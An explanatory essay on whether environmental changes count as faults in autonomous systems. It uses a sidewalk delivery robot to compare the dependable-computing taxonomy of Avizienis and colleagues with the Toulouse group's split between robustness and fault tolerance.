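# Robustness and fault tolerance in autonomous systems: is a change in the environment a fault?

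## Faults, errors, failures and the line between a system and its environment

Engineers want machines that work without close human supervision, such as driverless cars, drones, space probes and delivery robots, to be fault-tolerant and robust. A fault-tolerant machine keeps doing its job even when one of its parts has broken or contains a design mistake. Robustness is a less precise term, but in one influential usage it means coping with trouble from the surroundings, such as bad light or an unexpected obstacle, while fault tolerance means coping with trouble in the machine itself. Whether these are different kinds of trouble depends on what counts as a fault. Most of the vocabulary for that question comes from dependable computing, a branch of engineering whose specialists began to agree on their terms in 1980.

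A small robot carries restaurant meals along city pavements. It has four wheels with a motor each, a camera, a GPS receiver and a radio link to a remote operator. One day a wheel motor breaks halfway up a kerb ramp, and the robot stops. Another day the robot turns into a low evening sun, the camera image goes white, the software can no longer tell pavement from road, and the robot stops. The camera is undamaged, and its picture returns when it is shaded. In both cases the robot does not deliver the meal. Did it have a fault on both days, or only on the day the motor broke?

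Both days had real counterparts in 2026. On 15 January a Coco Robotics robot stalled on a railway line in Miami for about 15 minutes until a train destroyed it. The company blamed a "rare hardware failure", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). In March two robots crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within two days of each other. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), an article on the site of a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory, gives both companies' explanations. Coco, which owned one of the robots, attributed its crash to muted light and an operator's judgment and said it "was not a sensor malfunction". The chief executive of Serve Robotics, which owned the other, said that three sensors had failed at once. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) states more precisely that all three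 of the Serve robot's sensor systems failed to detect the wall. A working sensor can fail to detect clean glass, so it is unclear whether anything in that robot was broken.

### System, environment and service

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A system is any entity that interacts with other entities, including machines, programs, people and the physical world. Those other entities make up its environment, and the boundary separates the system from them. The delivery robot's environment includes the sun, the ramp, the pedestrians, the customer, the remote operator and the GPS satellites. A system consists of components, each of which is also a system, down to parts whose inner structure nobody needs to examine. The robot's motor is therefore a system too, and the rest of the robot is part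 of the motor's environment.

The function of a system is what its makers intend it to do, and the functional specification is their description of that function. Service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the function, which is slightly different from meeting the specification. Suppose the specification requires the robot to bring a meal to an address within forty minutes. A robot that arrives after thirty minutes with the soup spilled has met the specification, but Avizienis and colleagues would still count a failure and trace it to a fault in the specification. They concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only afterwards, by their consequences. This matters for the day of the low sun, because the people who wrote the robot's specification may never have considered sunsets.

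### From fault to failure on the day the motor died

Avizienis and colleagues distinguish failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, where "state" includes the physical condition of the parts as well as the contents of memory. A fault is what someone judges or supposes to be the cause of an error.

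Suppose months of vibration have worn away the insulation at one spot in a motor's winding. The worn spot is already a fault, but it is dormant because the motor draws little current on flat pavement and turns normally. The kerb ramp demands more torque, so the current rises and the winding shorts. The fault is now active because it has produced an error. The motor stops delivering torque, which is a failure of the motor, but the customer can't notice anything yet. The error then spreads inside the robot. The wheel stands still while the navigation software keeps counting the turns it has ordered, so the robot's estimate of its position drifts from its true position, and the three working wheels push the body sideways. The robot itself fails only when it has come to rest across the ramp and the forty minutes run out, because the error has then reached the service the customer receives.

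Many errors never cause a failure. The three remaining motors might be strong enough to climb the ramp, or the robot might already be rolling downhill to its depot and no longer need the fourth. Avizienis and colleagues say the outcome depends on how much redundancy the system's structure has and whether the system ever needs the damaged part of its state.

People working at different levels also label the same events differently. To the motor's manufacturer, the worn insulation is the fault and the dead motor is the failure. To the robot's designers, the dead motor is the fault. To the restaurant, the fault in the evening's service is the robot that never came. An investigator could also trace the causes back from the insulation to the vibration, then to the engineer who chose a cheap motor mount, and then to the manager who set the budget. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference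 slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, marks the idea of a fault as context-dependent and calls it a "facility for stopping recursion". In other words, the fault is the cause at which someone stops asking why, and where they stop depends on their purpose.

The low-sun example fits most of this scheme. The white image leaves the kerb off the robot's map, which is an error, and the missed meal is a failure. The possible causes are the sun, which was in its usual place, the camera, which worked as built, and perhaps a designer who never tested the robot at that hour. The chain from fault to error to failure does not by itself settle which of these, if any, is the fault, because a fault is by definition somebody's judgment about a cause.

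Other traditions order the terms differently. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that fault, error and failure lack consistent meanings across standards. In the standard Khlaaf follows, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an error can also be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. The error then leads to the fault, whereas in the 2004 order the fault leads to the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still uses the 2004 order, applying it to software agents built on language models. But it defines a failure as a violation of the service specification, so the upside-down soup would count as a failure only if the specification had ruled it out.

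### Four means, and how recovery works

Engineers have four ways to make a system dependable, meaning that its users have good reason to trust its service. Fault prevention keeps faults from arising, for instance through a better motor mount. Fault removal finds and corrects them, on the test bench or in the workshop. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are present, how many more will come and what they will do. Fault tolerance keeps the service from failing when faults are present. Tolerance is needed because the other three are imperfect. Avizienis and colleagues point out that no development method keeps out every fault, that a repair can introduce a new one, and that bought-in components usually contain some already.

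Broken parts may not be the most common kind of fault. The slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell give rough shares of failures from non-malicious faults. In computer systems such as back-end servers, physical faults inside the machine cause about 10 per cent of these failures and development faults about 60 per cent. In larger controlled systems, such as airliners and the telephone network, mistakes by people interacting with the system are the largest source, at 40 to 50 per cent, and closer analysis often traces those mistakes to development as well. The figures are more than twenty years old and do not cover delivery robots specifically, so they are at best a hint about what causes such robots to fail.

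Fault tolerance starts with error detection. During service, the robot's controller can compare the wheel speed it ordered with the speed it measures, and a watchdog timer can raise an alarm when a component stops reporting on time. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, 2004) describes a mobile robot, RoboX, that had watchdogs on its critical functions and a check on its maximum speed. While service is suspended, a morning test at the depot that loads each motor in turn might expose the worn insulation before any customer depends on the robot.

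Detection by itself rescues nothing. In Miami, NDTV reported, someone from the food-delivery firm Uber Eats had phoned the robot's operator to say where it stood, and the train arrived before anyone acted. Recovery has to follow, and its first task is to clear the error from the system's state, for which there are three techniques:

- **Rollback** returns the system to a saved earlier state, called a checkpoint. If the robot's navigation program crashes, it can restart from the map it stored ten seconds before. Lussier and colleagues note that saving states costs time and resources and suits hard real-time deadlines badly. Rollback also does nothing for a burnt winding, because no checkpoint holds a spare motor.
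- **Rollforward** takes the system to a new state from which it can carry on, possibly with reduced service. The robot might go into a slow three-wheel mode, or pull over to the edge of the pavement and call for help.
- **Compensation** uses redundancy that the state already contains. If the other motors take up the load at once, or if three position estimates go to a vote and the odd one loses, service continues without a break.

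A design that compensates all the time, whether or not it has detected an error, masks faults, so they can go unnoticed. The robot could climb ramps on three motors for weeks, and nobody would know that the fourth had failed until a second one failed too. Practical designs therefore generally combine masking with error detection.

Clearing the error does not remove the fault that caused it, so recovery usually includes handling the fault too. The system diagnoses which component is responsible, isolates it, reconfigures itself to work without it and restarts. On the ramp, this means identifying the left rear motor as the cause, cutting its power, loading control software for three wheels and setting off again.

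All of this protects only against the faults that the designers assumed. Identical spare units help when hardware breaks down in one unit at a time, but not when every copy shares a design mistake, so designers who fear such mistakes build the redundant units differently. The assumption that units fail one at a time also looks weak in the low-sun example, because a second camera of the same type, pointing the same way, would go white at the same moment.

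### Why nobody can list a street

Lussier and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that selects and carries out actions through planning, execution control, and situation recognition or diagnosis, and that may also learn. In the delivery robot, planning picks the route. Execution control breaks the route into smaller tasks and supervises them. Situation recognition identifies circumstances likely to affect the robot's behaviour, such as a crowd at a crossing, and diagnosis works out which part of the state is wrong after a check has raised an alarm. Learning uses earlier trips to improve the models behind these functions. They say execution control has to react to failures that come from the system itself or from its environment, so the same software would have to respond on both of the robot's bad days.

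A machine needs such functions because its makers cannot specify the right response to every situation in advance. Unlike a lift, which travels in a shaft its builders made, the delivery robot travels in streets that other people built for other purposes and keep changing. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that developers cannot foresee everything an automated vehicle will meet over its lifetime. Drawing on work by Burton and Herd, they distinguish the uncertainty of the open world from the uncertainty of observation, such as sensor noise or a limited field of view, and from the complexity of the system itself. Engineers can reduce all three, but Nolte and colleagues hold that the uncertainty of the open world will never go away entirely, and they conclude that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles in the field. *A Local Agentic AI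 Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) goes further, stating that the operating environment may be underspecified, or even unknown, when the system is designed.

Operating conditions are hard to specify in advance, partly because they combine in so many ways. Ten conditions, such as light, rain, slope and crowding, with five levels each, make almost ten million combinations. Designers also do not know which conditions to list. After the Chicago crashes, Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, pointed out that winter dirt and snow make the glass of a bus shelter easier for a robot to detect, and that a rainstorm can make the same glass transparent again. An entry for "bus shelter" or "rain" would not have captured this. Developers can still limit where and when a machine may run. This limit is called the operational design domain, which Khlaaf defines as the specific operating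 conditions for which a system is designed to behave properly. It keeps the robot off motorways, but it does not list what can happen on a pavement.

### Moving the boundary

Whether a fault is internal or external depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose a technician at a satellite navigation service uploads faulty software and the satellites stop sending usable signals. If the system is the navigation service, the bad upload is an internal fault, the corrupted state of the satellites is an error, and the missing signal is a failure. If the system is the delivery robot, every part of it works as built, and the loss of signal comes from outside. Avizienis and colleagues list GPS among the infrastructure in a system's use environment, and in their scheme the failure of one system acts as an external fault on the systems it serves. The delivery company could also draw the boundary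 around its whole operation, including the positioning service it buys, and the lost signal would then be internal again.

The satellites are in the same condition in all three descriptions, but the remedies differ. The navigation service can roll back the upload, while the robot's designers can only arrange for the robot to steer by camera and wheel counts until the signal returns.

Practitioners do not always say which system boundary they mean. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where GPS does not reach, and lists signal loss among the failures the drone may experience. Signal loss is a failure of whatever link supplied the signal, but the drone's own service may still be correct, since its designers gave it the ability to retrace its path and land safely.

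Whether a person is part of the system also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Coco's remote operator chose to steer around a post by going through the bus shelter. If the system is the robot alone, that decision came from the environment. If the system is Coco's delivery service, the operator is a component and the mistake was internal. Coco's remedy, more training and clearer guidance for its operators, is consistent with the second view. A city that ran both the robots and the bus shelters could count the unmarked glass as a flaw in one of its own components. The low sun is outside any boundary an engineer could usefully draw.

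## The view that robustness concerns the environment and fault tolerance the machine

When the low sun stopped the delivery robot, all its parts were working. In 2004, Lussier and four colleagues at LAAS-CNRS, a public robotics and computing laboratory in Toulouse, put forward a view on which the robot lacked robustness in that case and needed fault tolerance only when its motor broke. They were trying to connect two research communities. Fault tolerance came from computing, and robustness from robotics, where people needed a word for coping with the very varied conditions a robot meets in an open environment. In 2005 the group took the argument further in *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems*, which concentrates on the software that makes a robot's decisions.

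### Seventeen definitions and four kinds of tolerance

Robustness is harder to define. Lussier and colleagues complain that scientists use the word often and vaguely, and they cite "strong and healthy" as a common definition of "robust". The Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems, had recorded seventeen definitions from different sciences. Lussier's group tre​ats all seventeen as versions of one idea, the delivery of correct service despite possibly adverse situations, and sorts them by the situations each one covers into four types of what it calls "situation tolerance".

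Tolerance of any situation, the broadest type, is correct service in both ordinary and adverse conditions, so a delivery robot that works on a dry afternoon already shows some of it. Tolerance of adverse situations counts only correct service outside nominal conditions. Tolerance of explicitly specified adverse situations is narrower still and covers only those listed in the specification, such as rain up to a stated intensity. Extra-tolerance is correct service in adverse situations beyond those in the specification, such as a pavement covered in confetti.

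The types overlap. Let N be the nominal situations, S the adverse situations in the specification, and U the unexpected ones. Tolerance of any situation covers N, S and U, tolerance of adverse situations covers S and U, and the remaining two types cover S alone and U alone. The difference between S and U matters in practice because a test team can work through S from the specification but cannot do the same for U, since any situation listed in advance would be expected.

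None of the four types is defined by its cause. A cracked gear and a low sun are both adverse situations, so a robot that copes with either is robust in the broad sense. Lussier and colleagues write that robustness is, strictly speaking, a superset of fault tolerance, because fault tolerance deals only with faults. They nevertheless reserve "robustness" for adverse situations that do not come from faults, because they think the distinction is useful. The division is therefore a proposal about how to use two words, and should be judged by whether it helps engineers.

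### The two definitions

In the 2004 paper, a system is fault-tolerant if it still delivers correct service when faults affect its "system resources". The paper's examples include a software fault, a malfunctioning sensor and a flat tyre. System resources include mechanical and electrical parts, such as tyres, joints and sensors, as well as processors, memory and software. Robustness is the delivery of a correct service in "implicitly-defined adverse situations" that arise from an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in lighting that affects the sensors. The lighting example is almost exactly the delivery robot's trouble with the sun.

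Separating problems in the environment from problems in the machine is useful in practice because they can need different remedies. A spare motor can replace one that has failed, but when conditions in the environment turn a camera's image white, a spare camera's image will turn white too. A team that records both incidents only as "robot stopped" may choose the wrong remedy.

A nail in the robot's path is part of the environment, and a robot that sees it and steers around it is robust. Once the nail has caused a flat tyre, the damage is in a resource of the system, and a robot that still reaches the customer on its three good tyres is fault-tolerant. The definitions therefore classify cases by where the problem is when the robot has to deal with it, regardless of where it originated. This rule is workable, but a robot may need both properties within a second to deal with one nail.

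The phrase "implicitly-defined" is harder to interpret, and Lussier and colleagues do not explain it. It plausibly refers to conditions that a specification implies without listing, as "city pavements in daylight" implies low sun, dogs and wet leaves. Read literally, the phrase then excludes from robustness any adverse condition that the specification does list. A robot that drives correctly through rain of the listed intensity would be meeting its specification, but would not count as robust or fault-tolerant for doing so. The group drops the phrase in *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems*, so robustness there also covers listed rain.

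| What the delivery robot copes with | In the specification? | Term in 2004, read literally | Term in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain up to a stated intensity | Yes | Neither | Robustness |
| Low sun that nobody thought of | No | Robustness | Robustness |
| A dead wheel motor | Yes | Fault tolerance | Fault tolerance |
| A software mistake that nobody suspected | No | Fault tolerance | Fault tolerance |

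Both definitions also require correct service. This is a problem in the second row, because if nobody foresaw a situation, there may be no intention to compare the service with. Suppose the robot waits in a doorway for six minutes until the sun has gone behind a roof, and then delivers the meal a little late. The makers never decided whether waiting was correct. The customer can still judge afterwards that a lukewarm meal was better than none, but this only makes the service acceptable, which is a weaker standard than correct and a more personal one, since another customer might have preferred a refund. The makers can set the standard for a dead motor in advance, for example by allowing ten extra minutes on three wheels. They can't do this for much of what falls under robustness, so a claim that a robot is robust is harder to check than a claim that it is fault-tolerant.

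### Planning on one side, watchdogs on the other

Robustness and fault tolerance also use different engineering techniques. For robustness, Lussier and colleagues treat planning as central, because a machine that can't choose its own actions is unlikely to cope with an uncertain environment. A planner can use least commitment planning, which leaves some choices open until they have to be made. The delivery robot's plan might require it to drop off two meals before it returns to the depot, without fixing which comes first. If roadworks block one street, the robot goes to the other customer first.

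A robot can recover from a failed plan in two ways. In replanning, it stops, enters a safe state if necessary, and makes a new plan from its present situation and remaining goals. In plan repair, it removes the actions that failed or have become impossible and keeps the rest. Repair is usually quicker. Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, add that the robot can carry on with the still-valid part of the plan during the repair. Below the planner, execution control can replace a failed task with an alternative, and it reports that the plan has failed only when no alternatives remain.

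On this view, robustness also includes managing uncertainty, for which Lussier and colleagues name fuzzy logic and Kalman filtering. A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the wheel counts put the robot 10 metres past a corner, with a variance of 4, and GPS puts it at 12 metres, with a variance of 1. The filter gives the GPS measurement a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 metres. This estimate is still uncertain, but it draws on both sources instead of depending on one.

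The mechanisms classed as fault tolerance include the watchdogs and speed checks already described for the tour-guide robot RoboX. A reasonableness check can also compare sensor readings with a mathematical model of the machine and raise an alarm when the two disagree. A "safety bag" intercepts commands and rejects those that break a set of safety rules. A component called R2C does this in the LAAS group's own robots, one of which worked as a museum guide in Toulouse. RoboX ran navigation and obstacle avoidance on one processor and face tracking and speech on another, so that an error in speech or face tracking could not spread to navigation. After detecting an error, a robot can go into a safe state, switch to another control mode, load a software patch, or find the failed component and move its work to others.

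The mechanisms overlap more than the two lists suggest. Putting the robot into a safe state is on the fault-tolerance list, but it is also a step in replanning. Functional redundancy, which means having different ways to do one job, appears on both lists. It provides robustness when a camera, a laser and a bumper make up for one another's limitations, and fault tolerance when other components take over from a failed one. Modality switching, in which the robot retries a failed action by another method that still works, also helps whether the camera is broken or only dazzled.

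Kalman filters are also used for both robustness and fault tolerance. In the example above, a GPS receiver stuck at 12 metres would pull the estimate towards 12 as the robot moved away, because the filter treats each reading as the true position plus ordinary noise. But the gap between prediction and reading would also grow, and engineers use that gap to detect faults. Crestani and colleagues list Kalman filters among the techniques for doing so. Planning can also help a robot tolerate faults. In *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (2024), the choice of plan depends partly on how reliable the robot's components are, so a robot with a doubtful motor might take a longer route to avoid a ramp.

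These overlaps do not refute the definitions, which classify trouble by its source rather than by the tools used to handle it. But they weaken one argument for the definitions, that designers must know which kind of trouble they face before choosing tools. This would be true if most tools handled only one kind. Designers do need to know this when choosing spare parts, but much less when choosing planners or sets of different sensors. The group's later experiments, which injected faults into planners, are also relevant to this argument.

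### Three ways to lose a bollard

For autonomous machines, the distinction between robustness and fault tolerance matters most in decision-making software, and Lussier and colleagues try to apply it there. They start from three desirable properties of such software. It is sound if its conclusions are true under the system's assumptions, complete if it will eventually reach every true conclusion, and tractable if the time and memory it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Many planning problems are too hard for software to have all three properties, so designers give up some soundness or completeness for speed. A fast planner may then report that no route exists when there is one.

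On this view, robustness techniques deal with unexpected changes in the situation and with incorrect knowledge caused by being unable to observe the environment fully. Fault-tolerance techniques deal with incorrect or incomplete knowledge caused by deficiencies in the system, with compromises designers made for efficiency, and with mistakes in the design or coding of the decision procedure.

If the delivery robot's map lacks a bollard, the planner may draw a route straight through it. On this view, the missing bollard is a matter for robustness if a parked van hid it when the robot mapped the street, or if the city put it up last night. It is a matter for fault tolerance if a bug in the mapping software deleted it. The planner receives the same wrong map in all three cases and produces the same bad route, so the classification doesn't help the robot while it is planning. It does help the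 person who has to repair the robot the next morning, since only the bug needs a programmer.

The scheme of Lussier and colleagues includes changes due to "environment and system dynamics" among the unexpected changes that belong to robustness. This fits poorly with a division between machine and environment, because the dynamics of the system, such as how far the robot rolls before it stops, are surely part of the machine. Lussier and colleagues may have meant fault-free behaviour that the planner failed to predict, in which case the scheme separates faults from everything else rather than the machine from its surroundings. The paper's conclusion, however, describes robustness simply as tolerance of "uncertainties of the environment".

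### One sentence in the specification

The distinction between robustness and fault tolerance does not match the distinction between environment and machine when developers have overlooked something. Lussier and colleagues divide faults into physical faults, design faults and interaction faults, and they define a design fault as one that people cause unintentionally while developing the system. The delivery robot's specification might require it to work with the sun as low as five degrees above the horizon. If the developers forget this requirement, and the robot stops because low sun turns the image white, the robot has a design fault. The adverse situation came from the environment, but the developers had undertaken to cover it. If the specification did not mention the sun, the same robot in the same light would lack robustness but have no design fault.

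The result is just as strange if the robot has a laser scanner that takes over when the camera goes white, so that the meal arrives. If the specification contains the sentence, the scanner has compensated for a design fault in the camera software, which is fault tolerance. If it doesn't, the scanner has made the robot robust, even though the robot and the street are the same in both cases.

A defender of the Toulouse view can reply that this is how it should be. Engineers judge correct service against what they intended, so they should judge faults the same way, and a buyer who asked for low-sun operation has a complaint that other buyers don't. This reply is reasonable, but it would let a company turn design faults into gaps in robustness by writing a thinner specification, without changing the robot. Avizienis and colleagues leave less room for this, because they allow the omission itself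 to be a fault in the specification. If the makers should have thought of sunsets, a failure caused by the unlisted low sun also traces back to a human mistake during development, and very little may be left for robustness to cover. How much is left depends on what designers can fairly be expected to foresee, and therefore on what a specification must include about the world.

Interaction faults are also hard to classify as a matter of either the environment or the machine. Lussier and colleagues define them as faults that result from interaction with other systems, including users, and give an operator's mistake as an example. A wrong command from a remote operator leaves the tyres, sensors and software intact, so it is unclear which system resource the fault affects. If the operator is outside the system boundary, the wrong command looks more like a problem in the environment. The general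 part of the paper treats coping with such mistakes as fault tolerance, but the special definitions for robots leave unclear whether it is fault tolerance or robustness.

### Mud on the lens

Lussier and colleagues concede that in practice it is not always easy to tell situations due to an uncertain environment from those due to faults in system resources, "especially input/output devices". They treat this difficulty as beyond the scope of their paper. It is a large exception for robots, because a robot uses such devices, its sensors and motors, to sense and act on its environment.

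Some failures in field records involve both the environment and the machine. *Fault Tolerance in Control Architectures for Mobile Robots* (Crestani and Godary-Dejean, 2012) summarises a study by Carlson of 24 ground robots of 15 models, used mainly in search and rescue and in military work. They ranged from a 3.6-kilogram crawler to a tank of more than 27 tonnes. The recorded sensor failures include blocked cameras, incorrect lighting, and moisture or mud on lenses. The Toulouse group gives incorrect lighting as an example of a situation for robustness, but this record counts it as a sensor failure. The most common failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot, and included gears that collected dirt and debris. The dirt comes from the environment, but a clogged gear is a damaged resource. To separate environmental changes from machine faults in these records, an engineer would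 have to decide how much mud on a lens makes a camera faulty.

### Who took the definitions up

Durand, Godary-Dejean and colleagues, roboticists at the University of Montpellier, followed this view most clearly. In *Fault Tolerance Enhancement using Autonomy Adaptation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2010), they repeat both definitions and say that robustness and fault tolerance differ in where the problem lies. They replace "correct service" with "suitable service", which is closer to the idea of acceptable service. But in the same introduction they write that internal faults and external ones, "coming from the environment", necessarily affect every system, and under that wording an unexpected obstacle could be a fault.

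Their experiment made little use of the distinction either. A small wheeled robot carried an object from one office to another. When its localisation software ran too slowly, the robot simplified the calculation. When an obstacle missing from its map blocked the way, it asked a human for help. When its sonar sensors failed, it continued more slowly, estimating its position from wheel movement alone, and asked for help again after bumping into something. The control software chose each response based on how severe the problem was and which functions still worked, regardless of whether the problem began in the corridor or in the robot.

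Two years later Crestani and Godary-Dejean restated the Toulouse definitions in a form that makes robustness a restricted kind of fault tolerance, whereas Lussier and colleagues had conceded that fault tolerance is part of robustness. Crestani and Godary-Dejean's survey then adopts a list of faults that includes the "exogenous event fault", an unpredictable change in the environment, and concludes that a fault-tolerant robot should detect and react to every fault on the list. By 2015 Crestani and colleagues were sorting the causes of failure under six headings: environment, sensor, actuator, energy, design and control architecture. They use "environment" for problems in how the robot perceives its environment.

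The Toulouse laboratory did not use the definitions consistently. In 2012 Powell, Ingrand and Killijian, three of the 2004 authors, wrote *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems* with Arlat and other colleagues. They still separated internal faults from adverse environmental situations, and noted that people sometimes call reliability in such situations "system-level" robustness. For their own tests, however, they used a definition from an IEEE standard, under which a component is robust if it functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

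They had a sensible reason, because they were testing the lowest layer of a robot's software, which receives requests from the layers above it and has to reject dangerous ones, such as a request to drive fast while the arm is extended. For that layer, the rest of the robot's software is the environment. If a bug in the planner causes a badly timed request, the robot as a whole has an internal fault, and the lowest layer needs robustness to withstand the request. The 2004 definitions can describe both levels, but only if the writer states each time which system they mean.

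Sotiropoulos (2018) drops the division more openly in *Test aléatoire de la navigation de robots dans des mondes virtuels*, a doctoral thesis at LAAS co-supervised by Ingrand. The thesis treats "external faults" and "adverse situations" as two names for the same thing, and defines robustness as the ability to handle an unexpected situation correctly. One of its examples is a security robot that knocked over a child in an American shopping centre in 2016, where the unexpected element was a very short person. This is close to extra-tolerance, one of the four types that the 2004 paper started from.

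In *A Fault Tolerant Control Architecture Based on Fault Trees*, the Montpellier group and Jérémie Guiochet of LAAS (Hereau, Godary-Dejean et al., 2021) use one set of diagrams for both environmental and machine problems in an underwater robot. They list "undesirable events" of every origin and trace how each could lead to a failed mission. The robot has eight thrusters. Its software detects a blocked thruster by the extra current it draws and shares the work among the others, as long as no more than one vertical and one horizontal thruster are out of action. They note that salt corrosion can block a thruster, and so can seaweed caught in the screw. On the 2004 definitions the seaweed is at least arguably the environment's doing, but the current rises and the software responds in the same way. In one trial they pulled the robot off course by its cable, and a module called the fault manager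 reported the deviation.

Recent robotics papers keep parts of the vocabulary. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds the term resilience for what makes up for gaps in reliability and robustness, and defines it as "being responsive and creative when facing task failures". In its example, a person tests the robot's reactions while it turns a door handle, and the robot may then try again, change its grasp or abandon the mission. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) counts a misaligned or jammed bolt as an "interaction fault", alongside perception faults and hardware faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), on software agents, distinguishes faults from environmental changes but puts both under robustness, with "fault robustness" for failures such as a service that does not respond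 in time and "environment robustness" for harmless changes such as a new date format. These few papers can't represent the whole field, but neither the bolting paper nor the one on software agents draws the line where the Toulouse group drew it.

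## The view that a harmful environment is an external fault

Lussier and colleagues in Toulouse took their definition of a fault from dependable computing, but they use "robustness" differently from Avizienis and colleagues, who wrote that definition. Avizienis and colleagues define robustness as "dependability with respect to external faults", meaning faults that originate outside the system boundary. On this view, an environment that harms a machine is a source of faults, and robustness belongs to the study of faults. Lussier and colleagues reserve the word for problems not caused by faults. Both papers date from 2004, and Jean-Claude Laprie, one of Avizienis's three co-authors, worked in the same Toulouse laboratory as Lussier.

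The two schools also disagree about how robustness relates to fault tolerance. Lussier and colleagues treat them as two abilities on the same level. For Avizienis and colleagues, robustness is an attribute, which a system has to some degree, and fault tolerance is one of four means of achieving such attributes. The delivery robot's designers could protect its memory from radiation with a metal shield, which is fault prevention, or with a code that corrects flipped bits, which is fault tolerance. Either would make the robot more robust, so on this view fault tolerance is a way to achieve robustness rather than an alternative to it.

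External faults are common enough to explain why researchers wanted to cover them. In their conference slides, Avizienis and colleagues attribute about 20 per cent of non-malicious failures in computer systems such as back-end servers to people interacting with the system, and about 10 per cent to physical interference from outside. In larger controlled systems, such as airliners and telephone networks, they attribute 40 to 50 per cent to people's mistakes and 15 to 20 per cent to physical interference. External faults would therefore account for roughly a third of failures in the first group and more than half in the second.

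The definition of robustness took time to settle. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, defines it as dependability with respect to external faults and, a few lines away, with respect to erroneous inputs. These definitions differ because a cosmic ray that passes through a memory chip is an external fault but not an input. Laprie's later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, kept the reference to external faults and used "resilience" for dependability that persists through changes.

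### Eight questions and thirty-one classes

Avizienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two options. A fault arises during development or operation, lies inside or outside the system boundary, has a natural or human cause, affects hardware or software, and is permanent or transient. The other three viewpoints apply only to faults with a human cause. They cover whether the person meant to do harm, whether they acted deliberately or by mistake, and whether the fault came from an accident or a lack of competence.

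Eight questions with two answers each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but most make no sense. Lightning, for example, has no intentions and cannot be incompetent. Avizienis and colleagues found 31 likely combinations and expected that more might be found. An earlier scheme by Laprie, reproduced in *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015), had five viewpoints and 17 classes.

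The 31 classes fall into three overlapping groups. Development faults arise before the system enters service and include programming mistakes, production defects, hidden malicious code and deliberate compromises, such as choosing a cheap camera to save money. Physical faults are all the faults that affect hardware. Interaction faults are all the external faults. They occur while the system is in use and make up 18 of the 31 classes, 16 with human causes and two with natural causes.

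Natural faults occur in more than one of these groups. A flaw that forms in a chip during production is a natural development fault, and wear in a motor is a natural internal fault that arises in operation. Two classes of natural fault, one permanent and one transient, cover interference from outside the system. Avizienis and colleagues give cosmic rays and solar flares as examples. Weather could belong only to these two classes.

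### The argument from vulnerability

The strongest reason to resist a sharp division between machine and environment comes from the concept of a vulnerability. The argument has three steps:

1. An external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability.
2. A vulnerability is an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system.
3. Therefore, whenever an external fault causes an error, and perhaps a failure, an internal fault is also among the causes.

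If this is right, nobody can separate failures caused by the environment from those caused by the machine, because every failure caused by the environment is also caused by the machine. The Toulouse definitions would still describe two kinds of problem, but any robot that failed for lack of robustness would also have had a fault.

The idea comes from computer security. If a program copies incoming data into a fixed space in memory without checking the length, an attacker can send too much data and take control. The attack is an external fault, and the missing check is an internal one. Avizienis and colleagues extend the idea to nature and say that radiation "exploits" a lack of shielding much as an intruder exploits a software flaw. They add that a vulnerability may be deliberate, since designers sometimes leave out protection to save money or make a system easier to use.

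But they state the first step in two ways. They call the prior presence of a vulnerability "necessary" for an external fault to cause an error when they introduce the term, but in discussing interaction faults they say that such faults "usually" need one. They do not explain the difference, and Laprie's later slides associate a vulnerability with external faults without using either word.

It matters whether a vulnerability is necessary for an external fault to cause a failure, or only usually present. Suppose a lorry drives onto the pavement and crushes the delivery robot. If a vulnerability is necessary, the robot had an internal fault, presumably that a lorry could crush it. Few engineers would report that as a fault, because a robot that could survive the lorry would be too heavy to operate safely among pedestrians. If a vulnerability is only usual, the lorry can be the whole explanation.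 But then the argument shows only that most failures brought on by the environment have an internal cause, and someone still has to identify the exceptions.

### A cosmic ray, a wrong weight and a foggy morning

Three mishaps show how well the classes fit. In the first, a cosmic ray flips a bit in the delivery robot's memory. In the second, a restaurant worker enters the weight of an order as 2 kilograms instead of 12, and the robot brakes too gently on a slope. In the third, fog hides a pedestrian from the robot's camera, which is working properly, and the robot drives into the pedestrian's path.

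| Viewpoint | Cosmic ray | Wrong weight | Fog, if it is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development or operational | Operational | Operational | Operational |
| Internal or external | External | External | External |
| Natural or human-made | Natural | Human-made | Natural |
| Hardware or software | Hardware | Software | Unclear |
| Malicious or not | Does not apply | Not malicious | Does not apply |
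| Deliberate or not | Does not apply | Not deliberate | Does not apply |
| Accident or incompetence | Does not apply | Accident | Does not apply |
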